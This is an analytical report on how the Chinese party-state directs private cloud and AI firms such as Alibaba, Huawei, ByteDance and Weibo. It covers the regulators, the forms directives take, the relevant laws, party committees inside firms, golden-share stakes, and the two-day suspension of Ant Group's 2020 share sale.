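# How the Chinese party-state directs private cloud and AI firms in practice

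## Who can give orders to a private Chinese technology firm, and in what form?

The Chinese party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads, directs the country's large cloud computing and artificial intelligence companies, most of which it does not own. A directive may be a law, a published order, a private notice or a spoken request, and it may come from a ministry in Beijing, a city government or the party itself. Foreign governments, customers and investors disagree about how much control this gives the party-state, partly because they lump different acts together. For example, police who ask for a user's records and officials who cut the power to a data centre are both giving orders, but they rely on different laws and need very different amounts of help from the firm.

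### The firms

Alibaba, which started in online retail, runs mainland China's largest cloud business, renting out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* puts spending on such services at $14.7 billion for that quarter. Alibaba took 37 per cent. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, took 17 per cent, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, took about 10 per cent.

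The consultancy Frost & Sullivan measures a narrower market, the cloud services on which customers build and run AI. *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告：阿里云占比40.1%，超第二至第四名总和* (2026), on the trade site IT168, gives the consultancy's market-share figures for 2025, and *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026), on the financial news site 金融界, gives its ranking for the first half of 2026. The market was worth 58.1 billion yuan in that half-year, almost as much as in the whole of 2025.

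| Firm | All cloud infrastructure, Q4 2025 | AI cloud, 2025 | AI cloud, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 37% | 40.1% | 42% |
| Huawei | 17% | outside the top four | outside the top five |
| Tencent | about 10% | outside the top four | fourth |
| Baidu | no figure | 16.6% | third |
| ByteDance (Volcano Engine) | no figure | 13.4% | second |
| SenseTime | no figure | 7.1% | fifth |

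Huawei ranks second in one ranking and is not among the leaders in the other, so which company is "China's second-largest cloud" depends on what the analyst counted. Alibaba ranks first in both.

ByteDance matters more than its share of the cloud market suggests. It owns the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The same paper maps more than 1,000 data centres in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and finds that one company leases a fifth of that capacity. *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (ServerNews, 2026) identifies the company as ByteDance and adds that it rents most of its space from other operators. An official who wants to affect ByteDance's computing can therefore go to ByteDance or to those operators.

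China's state-owned telecom companies also run large clouds. The state controls these companies outright, so the question of how it directs private firms does not apply to them.

### What counts as private

Here, a private firm is one that no state shareholder controls, even if a state body holds a small stake. Such firms are hard to count because estimates of state ownership vary widely. Official statistics treat a company as state-owned when the state has more than half of the equity or some other controlling stake, which gave 325,800 state-owned companies in 2017. *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares that figure with several other estimates. The economist Franklin Allen and his coauthors traced ownership chains through a dataset of 40 million firms and found 539,238 companies in which the state held at least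 half. With the threshold at 30 per cent, they found 628,554. A second team, which includes Chang-Tai Hsieh and Chong-en Bai, followed joint ventures and found 3.6 million companies with some connection to the state, however remote, in 2019.

Hsieh and his colleagues also found that, of the 1,000 largest private owners, 78 per cent had a state connection and 63 per cent had a direct one, meaning that they held at least a tenth of a joint venture alongside a state owner. But a joint venture in one subsidiary is weak evidence of who runs the parent, and CSIS cautions that such links do not amount to direct control.

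In *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?*, Kennedy and Mazzocco (2023) point out that a government can gain effective control with a small minority stake, and that every firm, whoever owns it, has reason to seek the party-state's protection where the rule of law is weak. Both points seem right, so a shareholder list is not enough to tell whether a firm will obey a particular directive. The list also does not show the channels inside the company: party committees among the staff, and "golden shares", which are state stakes, usually of one per cent, that carry special rights.

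### The bodies that issue directives

No single office commands the technology sector. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law makes the cyberspace affairs departments, headed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), responsible for overall coordination. Telecoms regulators, the police and other agencies each supervise their own field, and other rules define the duties of local governments from the county level up.

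| Body | What it supervises | What it can withhold or stop |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, data security, public AI services | Content, apps, the launch of a chatbot |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecoms, data centre and cloud businesses | Operating licences |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime, security grading of networks | Illegal sites and services |
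| State Administration for Market Regulation | Competition, mergers, consumer protection, company registration | Mergers, exclusive contracts |
| People's Bank of China, the central bank | Payments, credit data, financial stability | Payment licences |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | Large investments, energy use, national computing plans | Project approvals |
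| Provincial and city governments | Local enforcement, land, power, subsidies | Sites, electricity, local funding |

The CAC is a state agency that shares its staff and leadership with a party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the party office as one of the law's two principal drafters. The same organisation therefore helps write the rules as a party office and enforces them as a state agency. A firm that receives a call from it has little reason to ask whether the caller speaks for the party or the state.

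Local governments have different incentives from the central government. They collect taxes from successful companies and compete to attract them, and they have long offered favoured firms what Hsieh and his colleagues call "special deals". In a 2019 experiment that CSIS describes, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu surveyed Chinese firms that were looking for investors. On average, the firms disliked investors with government ties, especially those with ties to the central government. They showed no significant dislike of ties to local governments below the provincial level, perhaps because they expect these governments to put business first. A city that hosts a company's headquarters may well soften or delay Beijing's demands on the company.

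A large firm answers to many of these bodies at once, and the part of its business affected depends on which one acts. Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, for instance, falls under the central bank for its payments business and under the CAC for its data handling.

### The forms an order takes

Statutes and ministry rules are the most visible form of order. They are public, apply to everyone, and take effect on a stated date. They seldom require a particular company to take a specific action on a given day, so officials need a more specific instrument for that.

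A published order or penalty decision usually names the firm, the fault and the legal ground, and often sets a rectification period in which the firm must correct the fault. These are the best documented of the individual directives, but the public record can still be incomplete. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app collected data on which other apps its users installed and deleted. Cyberspace officials ordered the company to make corrections, warned it and fined it. The article names neither the company nor the app, so readers cannot check when the collection stopped.

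In a regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, officials summon a firm's executives and tell them what must change. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law provides the legal basis where a network carries significant security risks or has suffered a security incident. Any competent department at provincial level or above may summon the company's legal representative or the person in charge, and the company must then make the changes officials require. The article itself sets no penalty and does not require the interview to be made public. Regulators often announce an interview in a notice of a few paragraphs that lists general failings but leaves out the detailed demands.

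Of the forms an order can take, window guidance leaves the fewest traces. The term comes from central banking, where officials informally told lenders how much credit to extend. It now covers any unpublished advice that firms are expected to follow, such as a phone call, a meeting or a message to a compliance department, and the advice may not cite any law. Outsiders learn of it when an employee talks to a journalist, when a listed company has to explain itself to investors, or when several competitors change course in the same week. Officials can also deny having given it, which suits those who want a result without taking responsibility for the policy.

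Officials often use these forms in sequence in a single case. They may begin with a call, move to a summons if the call does not work, and publish a penalty last. The published document then appears weeks or months after the process began.

### What the general laws require

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 is the broadest of the relevant statutes. The legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. It binds every "network operator", a term that takes in owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services over them, and so every firm in the table of cloud companies. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University, the provisions that bear most on directives are these:

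- Article 30: operators must give technical support and assistance to the police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crime in accordance with law.
- Articles 49 and 52: operators must stop the transmission of prohibited information when they find it, and must do so when regulators demand it. They must also keep records. For prohibited material from abroad, regulators notify "relevant institutions" to block it.
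- Article 50: app stores must stop serving a developer once they know that its software contains malicious programs or prohibited information.
- Article 60: on the decision or approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, authorities may temporarily restrict network communications in specified regions.
- Article 67: operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could severely harm national security or public welfare, must stop using products that have skipped or failed a required security review.
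- Article 69: a firm that does not stop prohibited information faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious, the limit rises to 2 million, and for exceptionally severe consequences to 10 million. In the two graver tiers regulators may also suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke the operating licence.

The maximum fine is about $1.5 million, less than 0.05% of Alibaba's 2025 AI cloud revenue, which Frost & Sullivan put at 23.9 billion yuan. A company of that size has more to fear from suspension, loss of its licence, and personal fines of up to 1 million yuan on the managers responsible.

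Under Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, organisations must cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, though the agencies must first go through an approval procedure. Article 48 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusal. Article 36 forbids firms from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Article 24 creates a national security review of data activities, and its decisions cannot be appealed.

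The National Intelligence Law of 2017 comes up more often in foreign debates than any other Chinese statute. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Kennedy and Mazzocco read the law as requiring all firms to hand over whatever information the authorities consider necessary for national security. The text also supports a narrower reading, since it limits cooperation to what other laws allow. But that limit protects a firm only as far as the firm can enforce it, and a firm that sued an intelligence agency in a Chinese court would depend on judges whom the party also leads.

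The Emergency Response Law covers disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. Its revised version took effect on 1 November 2024 and, as China Daily (2024) reported, specifies how governments set up emergency command bodies and who sits on them. Article 12 allows governments from the county level up to requisition equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles in an emergency, with compensation. When public order breaks down, governments may also control equipment, facilities and electricity supply within a specified area. Under Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, a cyber incident that grows into a wider emergency falls under the Emergency Response Law.

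### Helping, stopping and taking over

Most of these provisions require the firm to assist the state but do not give officials direct control of its systems. The firm's own engineers find the records, delete the posts or change the software, so officials depend on their skill and honesty. The engineers could work slowly or do only part of what was asked, and an outsider would struggle to detect it.

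The power to order a firm to stop operating goes further, because once a regulator revokes a licence or closes an app, continued operation is illegal. If the firm doesn't comply, officials can turn to a third party, such as an app store, telecoms carrier or landlord, to enforce the order. This is often quicker because the third party isn't losing a product of its own.

Officials have far fewer powers to take over a firm's systems. No article of the Cybersecurity Law authorises them to seize a private company's servers and run them. Article 60 comes closest to a power to switch services off, but it covers communications in a region, requires the State Council's involvement and is temporary. The requisition power in the Emergency Response Law seems intended for disasters such as floods and earthquakes, though "equipment" and "facilities" are broad enough to include a server hall. Article 17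 of the National Intelligence Law similarly lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications tools, premises and buildings. Officials who requisitioned a data centre would still need the company's staff and passwords to keep services running, because a modern cloud spreads each customer's work over many machines and sites. They would need less expertise to shut a site down, since they could simply cut the power.

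### Two clocks and an incomplete record

Speed is easier to compare across cases than "control", if we separate two measures. Time to first effect runs from an order to the first visible change. Time to full compliance runs from the order until the firm has done everything required. Suppose a regulator tells a company on Monday to withdraw a chatbot feature and delete the data behind it. If the company removes the feature on Tuesday but takes several months to finish deleting the data, time to first effect is one day and time to full compliance is several months. A newspaper report on Wednesday would capture only the time to first effect.

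Both measures of a firm's response time start from an uncertain date. If officials warned the firm privately before they published anything, counting from the publication date makes the firm look faster than it was. The date of full compliance is even less certain, because often the only evidence is a regulator's announcement that rectification is complete, or the quiet return of a service. Where there is no such announcement, as in some cases, the date is best recorded as "unknown".

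Other public information is also limited. Kennedy and Mazzocco note that the Chinese government has made company registration files harder to obtain. ByteDance is unlisted, so it does not publish the accounts required of listed companies. Even China's data centre capacity is uncertain, and Everlyn and colleagues found published estimates that differed by a factor of 15.

The largest gaps in the public record are unpublished orders and quiet refusals. When a firm promptly obeys window guidance and nobody leaks it, the party-state's success goes unrecorded and directives look rarer than they are. When a firm stalls, pleads technical difficulty or does half of what officials asked, neither side has much reason to publicise it, because the company would look disobedient and the regulator weak. Published cases tend to be ones that officials wanted people to see, so a high rate of obedience among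 them is weak evidence of how firms respond to unannounced orders.

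## What power do party committees and one per cent state shares give officials inside a firm?

Besides regulators' letters and phone calls, officials have two ways to influence a private company from the inside. Most large firms have a party committee or party branch among their employees, and a few have sold a one per cent "golden share" to a state-backed investor. A committee gives the party information about the firm and some influence over promotions and, in media businesses, over what users see. A golden share can add a board seat and a veto over certain content decisions. There is much less evidence that officials use either one to order a firm to switch off a service or a server.

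### How a firm comes to have a party organisation

Article 18 of China's current Company Law, which took effect on 1 July 2024, calls for party organisations in companies, in accordance with the party's constitution, and obliges companies to provide "the necessary conditions" for their activities. It applies to both private and state-owned companies and mentions no power over business decisions. The article carries over the old Article 19, which China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) gives in English. China's first Company Law, in force from July 1994, also provided for party activity in companies.

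*“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Aifang Ma, 2025) sets out the party constitution's membership thresholds for party organisations. Three members are enough for a branch, 50 for a "general branch" and more than 100 for a committee, though a higher party body can approve a committee in a smaller firm. Companies with fewer than three members can share a branch with their neighbours. In 2020, six party members from five internet companies in Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, formed a joint branch. Firms pay the running costs of these organisations because a 2014 notice from the party's personnel department and two state bodies treats those costs as a management expense.

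The three-member rule is loosely enforced. A firm with enough members may still have no branch because it lacks a suitable secretary or because employees never transferred their membership from an earlier job. According to Ma, local party bodies have seldom punished such firms, particularly those that did not attract their attention.

The share of private companies with a party organisation has depended on how hard the party pushed for them. At the end of 1999, only 1.5 per cent of China's 1.58 million private companies had one. The share rose to 6 per cent in 2003 and 21 per cent in 2010. In 2012 the party ordered a drive to reach the whole private sector, and by 2017 the share was 73 per cent. Among the 500 largest private companies, it was 92 per cent by 2020. These figures don't measure what the organisations do, and a significant number of the new ones were inactive.

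Ma also checked the 100 leading internet companies in a 2020 industry ranking. Eleven were state-owned. Of the other 89, 76 had a party organisation, and 57 of those set up their first in 2013 or later. Only 18 of the 100 companies mentioned party work on their own websites, so she searched news reports and other sites for information on the rest.

### Who sits on the committee, and who chooses the secretary

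Under party rules issued in 2000, the party members in a private firm elect their own leaders. A higher party body may send or appoint a leader if conditions for an election "are not ready", which the rules don't define, so officials can impose a secretary. In large firms they seem to have little need to, because the members usually elect someone from senior management.

According to a 2021 party account quoted by Ma, all 722 companies on cyberspace offices' lists of important internet companies had party organisations, and in 76.7 per cent of them a senior manager was also the party secretary. That manager is often the head of personnel or public relations. An interviewee in the South China Morning Post's *Why PR chiefs are running Communist Party branches at China tech firms* said that private and foreign companies see the committee as a way to get closer to local authorities. He said it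 has little influence over how the business is run, so companies give the job to an executive who already handles staff or outside relations.

By contrast, Article 170 of the Company Law, which applies only to state-owned firms, gives the party organisation a leadership role and has it discuss major business matters. These matters, known as the "three majors and one large", are major decisions, senior appointments, major projects and large payments, and the party organisation discusses them before the board does. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, believes that no other country's national law lets its main political party take part directly in corporate governance without owning shares.

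| | State-owned firm | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Company Law | Article 170: party organisation leads and discusses major business | Article 18: company provides conditions for party activities |
| Secretary | Usually also chairs the board; the party selects the firm's leaders | Usually a manager; members elect, higher party bodies can appoint |
| Major decisions | Party meeting first, then the board | Board and managers; party rules suggest inviting the secretary to important meetings |

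The lawyers Zeng interviewed in 2020 and 2021, who worked for or advised state-owned firms, described boards that had become largely nominal, with the real discussion held in the party meeting and the board mostly handling paperwork. Scholars at the party's training school disagree, arguing that the procedure leaves directors' discretion intact. But in the core firms under central government control, the same person was party secretary and board chair in more than 90 per cent of cases between 2013 and 2017, so a board that disagreed with the party committee would often have been opposing its own chair.

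A private firm's party secretary has no legal standing comparable to that of its legal representative. Under Article 11 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a company bears the consequences of what its legal representative does in its name. The law gives the party secretary no such power to bind the company. Under the Cybersecurity Law, regulators also summon the legal representative or the person in charge to interviews. A secretary who wants a server switched off has to persuade a manager, unless the secretary is also a manager.

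### Four private companies in Guangdong

Outsiders rarely see how a party committee works. In September 2023 a team of foreign researchers visited four private companies in the southern province of Guangdong, and they published the results in 2026. They interviewed the party secretary at two of the companies and other senior people at the other two. They also toured the premises and read policy documents, company filings and the charters of listed firms.

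| Company | Staff | Party members | Secretary's job in the firm | Main party work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTE, electronics | 6,000 | about 1,700 | Chief strategic resources officer | Company culture, training, charity |
| NetEase, games and internet services | 30,000 | 1,331 | A vice-president | Reviewing news and advertising at sensitive times |
| Lion TCR, biotechnology | about 180, of whom 60 in Guangzhou | no figure | No top manager on the committee | Showing support for local campaigns |
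| Haoyuan, tourism | 550 | 66 | Director of arts and decorations, also a vice-president | Study sessions and events |

CVTE comes closest to the state-owned model. Under a principle called "one post, two jobs", each manager on its seven-member party committee has a party role that matches their company job. The head of risk control handles party discipline, and the personnel manager handles party organisation. Seventeen branches report to the committee, two in the head office and one in each business unit. However, neither the chief executive nor any board member sits on the committee, and the party members elect its secretary.

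The researchers took the personnel manager's seat on the committee as a sign that the party dominates appointments at CVTE. They may be right, but the manager is also an employee whom the company can promote or dismiss, and may use the committee to serve management. We can't tell from an organisation chart which side influences the other. We would need examples of candidates whom the committee backed and management opposed, and the study has none.

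NetEase is the most useful of the four here because it is a large internet company listed in New York and Hong Kong. It formed its party committee in 2013. The secretary is one of twelve vice-presidents, and the other four or five members come from a central management group of thirty, usually including the personnel director and the editor-in-chief of company publications. Party members elect the committee, but senior managers appear to have a strong say in who stands. As at CVTE, neither the chief executive nor any board member belongs to the committee.

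NetEase's director of public affairs told the researchers that the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions and did not run staff training or company culture. Its influence on content is easier to see. During the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a patrol team guided by the party committee checked news pages against the party's line and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. In this case the committee directed day-to-day work, though on a small scale and at times when Chinese media expect extra scrutiny. It is unknown how many of the suggestions the company adopted, or how quickly.

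Local officials asked Lion TCR, a company headquartered in Singapore, to set up a party organisation when it opened its Guangzhou branch in 2016. The chief executive called the organisation's function symbolic. A local government fund invested in the company's latest funding round, which probably gives officials more influence than the party organisation does. Haoyuan is a family business whose founder makes the commercial decisions. He sits on a provincial political advisory body and entertains local party leaders at his resort, so he has little need for a committee to tell him what they want.

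The sample is small and may understate the party's power. Guangdong is known for relatively liberal economic policies, a local institute arranged the visits, and the interviewers visited each company only once. They made no recordings because the subject was too sensitive. A party secretary talking to foreigners has good reason to play down his power, and the NetEase executive had a further reason, since American investors and regulators dislike signs of party control. The four cases still show that a firm's party committee can be anything from a staffed hierarchy with 17 branches to a study group under the director of decorations.

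Data on listed companies also suggest that CVTE and NetEase are fairly typical of bigger firms. In 58.4 per cent of listed private companies, at least one member of the party organisation sits on the board, the supervisory board or the management team.

### What companies wrote into their charters

A private firm could give its party committee legal power over the business only through its charter, or articles of association. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) examined charter amendments by companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2018, when the party was pressing state-owned firms to adopt a template of ten provisions. Some provisions were symbolic, such as a reference to the party constitution. Others put party members into management posts and had the party supervise company personnel. The strongest gave the party committee decision rights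 that ranked above the board's.

The template was compulsory for state-owned firms, yet about 10 per cent of the listed ones had not adopted any of it by the end of 2018. Private firms did not have to adopt it, and Lin and Milhaupt could find no public government statement suggesting that they should, but nearly 6 per cent did so anyway. They were more likely to have politically connected directors or chief executives, and they mostly chose the symbolic provisions. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that these firms were signalling loyalty without giving the party an institutional role in decisions.

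The practice then spread quickly, and by 2022 almost half of listed private companies had written the party into their charters. About 82 per cent of these companies used the standard wording from the Company Law, which added no commitments beyond what the law already required. The remaining 18 per cent, or roughly one in eleven of all listed private companies, gave the party wider powers. Such clauses were most common in finance and real estate, where a third and 27 per cent of amending companies adopted them, compared with less than 8 per cent in commerce.

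Charters are an imperfect guide to practice. CVTE's committee had been active for about four years before the company's charter mentioned it in April 2022, and then only in the standard sentence. The figures also leave out the largest technology companies because they cover only firms listed on mainland exchanges. Alibaba and Baidu list in New York and Hong Kong, Tencent lists in Hong Kong, and Huawei and ByteDance are unlisted. NetEase, which also has no mainland listing, told American regulators in its report for 2022 that its articles contained no party charter and that no board member was a party official.

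### Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei

Little is public about the party committees at the four best-known firms beyond when some were founded and how many members they had. The current party secretaries and their other posts are unconfirmed, so it is uncertain whether these committees fit the pattern of being led by a personnel or public relations chief.

Alibaba's party organisation is the best documented. The company set up a party branch in 2000, a year after its founding, and had 3,300 party members by 2018, according to Ma. In March 2021 its Beijing software company formed its own committee. Global Times' *Alibaba Beijing office sets up a CPC committee* (2021) adds that party members made up more than 30 per cent of staff at the Beijing headquarters, and that the party secretary of Chaoyang, the office's district, attended the committee's founding. His presence fits a pattern in which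 committees tie a company to its local government as much as to the central government.

Alibaba has said that no executive's political affiliation influences its business decisions. A spokesperson made the statement in 2018, when the party's newspaper, People's Daily, revealed that the company's founder, Jack Ma, was a party member, Firstpost reported. The statement does not cover what the company's party committee does.

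Baidu formed a party branch in 2005 and turned it into a committee in 2011. Ma found a party organisation in every company in the top 30 of her ranking, including Tencent. It is unclear whether the two companies' founders are party members. Ma describes Baidu's Robin Li and Tencent's Pony Ma as members, but the 2018 People's Daily list, according to Firstpost, included both men without calling either a member. What their companies' committees do is also unclear.

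Huawei attracts the most suspicion and has made some effort to address it. In April 2019 its board secretary, Jiang Xisheng, took questions from foreign journalists on the company's ownership and governance, and Huawei (2019) published the transcript. Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere have complained that the company could not give more detail about what its party committee does. This secrecy could mean that the party controls the company. It is also possible that the committee does little and that Huawei, which formed joint ventures with state firms and officials in its early years, accepted it as political protection.

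### What a golden share buys

The rights attached to golden shares are easier to establish, at least at Weibo, the Chinese social media platform. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, so Weibo, a Cayman Islands company with foreign investors, runs the restricted parts of its business through Chinese companies that it controls by contract. The most important is Beijing Weimeng Technology (Weimeng). Four employees of Weibo or its parent company own 99 per cent of it on paper, but they have signed their votes over to a Weibo subsidiary.

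The other one per cent belongs to WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology, which paid 10.7 million yuan for it in April 2020. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls this investor simply a third-party minority stakeholder. It belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up. Besides its share of any dividends, the investor has these rights:

- It appoints one of Weimeng's three directors.
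- It can veto certain matters related to content decisions.
- It can veto certain future financings of Weimeng.

Weibo cannot undo the arrangement by itself. The four employees have given Weibo's subsidiary an option to buy their shares and pledged the shares to it, but WangTouTongDa has signed none of those contracts. Weibo says that it still controls Weimeng.

The price suggests that the investor bought the stake for its rights rather than for a return. At that price, the whole of Weimeng would be worth 1.07 billion yuan, or about $153 million. In 2025 alone, Weibo's subsidiary collected $652 million in service fees from Weimeng and the other companies that it controls by contract. Those fees take most of the profit out of Weimeng before any shareholder can claim it, so the equity is worth little as an investment.

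Those rights are real but mostly negative. One director can't outvote two, though he or she can presumably see board papers, ask questions and report back. A veto can block a decision about content. It does not let the investor write a post, delete one or tell an engineer to do anything. Weibo doesn't define the "certain matters" that the content veto covers, and they could be anything from the appointment of a chief editor to rules for trending topics. The annual report mentions no right to inspect user data, enter a server room or suspend the service. (How far Weibo obeys orders to remove posts is a separate matter, because the CAC can give such orders under the Cybersecurity Law whether or not it has a shareholder in the company.)

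The veto matters more than a one per cent stake suggests because of Weimeng's place in the group. Weimeng holds the internet content licence, the online culture permit and the domain names, and the companies that Weibo controls by contract bring in about 86 per cent of group revenue.

ByteDance and Alibaba have sold similar stakes. In April 2021 a state-backed investor took one per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing company and one of its three board seats. In January 2023 an investor linked to the CAC took one per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. The shareholder agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether they include the same vetoes as Weibo's.

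All three stakes are in businesses that publish or distribute content, and none is in a cloud subsidiary. It is unclear whether ByteDance's investor has any say over the chatbot Doubao, because a right over "content" might or might not cover text that a model writes. Weibo's terms would not give a shareholder in a content company authority over a sister company's data centres.

### Do committees carry operational orders?

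On paper, there is a chain of command for such orders. Since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, every province and nearly 80 per cent of prefecture-level cities have created an Internet Sector Party Committee, which supervises the party organisations inside local internet companies. Ma notes that other industries, such as textiles and cars, have no equivalent. The head of the local cyberspace office leads the committee and is also a deputy head of the local propaganda department. The official who regulates a company's content is therefore also the party superior of the company's party secretary.

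An official who regulates a company and is also its party secretary's superior in the party can order a feature withdrawn the same night by calling either the secretary or the company. If the secretary is also a vice-president, one call does both. This overlap makes it hard to refute the claim that party committees carry operational orders. It also makes the claim less important, because the regulator could get the same result without a committee.

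Much of the recorded work of party committees is study sessions, training and charity, and much of the rest concerns staff. The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?* describes cells that mainly recruited members and organized courses and social events. It also describes newer guidelines that require private companies to accept the party's decision-making power over human resources. According to Ma, committees now recommend party members for key management and technical posts. She cites 37 Interactive Entertainment, a games company where 46 per cent of senior managers were party members. But ambitious graduates in China often join the party long before they join a company, so that percentage does not show that the committee picked them.

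Party organisations come closest to a firm's operations in the field of content. Under pressure from party bodies in Beijing, Weibo formed a committee in 2015 and placed party members in content moderation jobs, where the party expected them to be stricter than their colleagues. NetEase's congress patrols are another example. Even here, committees are one of several channels, since propaganda departments also send daily guidance directly to content companies.

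The pattern of party organisations in private companies suggests that the party does not rely on committees to control servers. If it did, it would presumably have pushed hardest for them at the companies that run servers. Ma found no public sign of a party organisation at 13 of the private companies in her ranking, including a big-data company and two that run data centres, Doctor Peng and Beijing Sinnet. Content businesses almost always had one, even small ones near the bottom of the list, and a firm's line of work predicted party activity better than its economic weight did. This evidence is limited, because a company may have a branch and not advertise it, the ranking dates from 2020, and Baishan Cloud, a small cloud company in the same ranking, did have a party organisation.

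A committee might be more useful for checking whether a company's engineers have carried out an order than for delivering it. Party organisations report to local party bodies on employees' opinions and grievances, and under the party constitution they are also meant to supervise the firm's compliance with the law. A party member on the engineering staff could tell officials what the company leaves out of its public statements. This is an inference from the committees' duties, and none of the four Guangdong companies provided an example.

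Along with this information, party secretaries pass on firms' requests, including complaints about hiring, unfamiliar policies and unfair competition. Party bodies also nominate friendly entrepreneurs to legislatures and advisory councils, and Shenzhen's internet committee recommended 17 in early 2020. Zhou Hongyi, the president of the cybersecurity company 360 Group, joined the national advisory body in 2018 although he isn't a Communist Party member. In 2022 he proposed that Chinese cities build the kind of digital security services his company sells.

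Party organisations may be gaining power. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, reports that Xi is using his third term to extend the party's presence at the lowest levels of society, including in private companies. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* goes further, describing a campaign since mid-2021 to restore the party's political authority across the economy. Both describe the party's aims, but the wider dispute over how far it controls private business is about whether companies now behave differently. Growth in party membership and committees is only indirect evidence that they do.

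Alibaba's history is a reason not to overestimate the power that party committees give officials inside a firm. The company had had a party organisation for two decades when, in 2021, the state fined it more than 18 billion yuan for monopolistic practices. The party members inside the company had either failed to stop those practices or never tried to, so the state had to act through a regulator, which imposed a published penalty under statute.

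## How was Ant Group's share sale stopped in two days?

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Its initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) would have been the largest on record. Four regulators called in Ant's leaders on 2 November, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. Officials acted from outside the company and did not interfere with its computer systems. They then demanded changes to Ant's business, which took until at least July 2023.

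Ant runs Alipay, a payments app with more than a billion users. By 2020 it also lent to consumers through Huabei, a virtual credit card, and Jiebei, which makes short-term loans. The lending arm brought in nearly 40 per cent of Ant's revenue in the first half of that year, although banks supplied most of the money and carried most of the risk.

### From approval to suspension

On 14 September 2020 China issued rules for financial holding companies, which are groups that own several kinds of financial business. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, named Ant among the companies concerned, according to The Business Standard's *Timeline*. The rules did not hold up the share sale, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission gave its final approval for the Shanghai offering on 21 October.

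Three days later Ant's founder, Jack Ma, spoke at a Shanghai conference attended by senior financial officials. He said regulation was stifling innovation, accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops, and compared the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, to an old man's club. People close to Ma had urged him to soften the speech, according to *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020), which drew on interviews with officials, executives and investors.

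Ant still proceeded with the sale for another week. It set its share price on 26 October, and by 30 October individual investors had bid for about $3 trillion worth of shares. On 31 October a cabinet-level committee under Vice-Premier Liu He warned of risks in financial technology.

On Monday 2 November the central bank and the regulators of banking, securities and foreign exchange held a joint regulatory interview with Ma, Ant's executive chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. The regulators told them that Ant's consumer lending would face tougher scrutiny over capital and debt. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank.

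The exchange wrote to Ant the next day. In the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), it referred to the interview and to a change in financial technology regulation, which Ant itself had reported to the exchange. It concluded that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing", or the disclosure requirements. It cited two provisions:

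- Article 26 of the trial measures for registering share offerings on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies
- Article 60 of the exchange's own rules for reviewing such offerings

One of these articles requires the exchange to delay a listing if a major event affects the conditions for the offering or the information the company must disclose, according to *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut* (Du, 2020). The exchange did not accuse Ant of breaking any law.

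### Who had to act

The Shanghai exchange's decision covered only the Shanghai listing. In a notice to investors that day, Ant Group (2020) said it had heard from the Shanghai exchange and had therefore decided to suspend the Hong Kong listing too. Du reported that the Hong Kong exchange announced the halt without comment. No mainland regulator publicly gave the Hong Kong exchange any order.

Stopping the sale therefore took little work. The Shanghai exchange withheld the listing, Ant issued a notice, and investors in Hong Kong got their money back in two instalments, without interest. Ant could not have gone ahead in Shanghai on its own, because an exchange must admit shares before they can trade there. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) describes Ant's choice of the STAR Market as a major win for mainland exchanges, so the Shanghai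 exchange also had something to lose.

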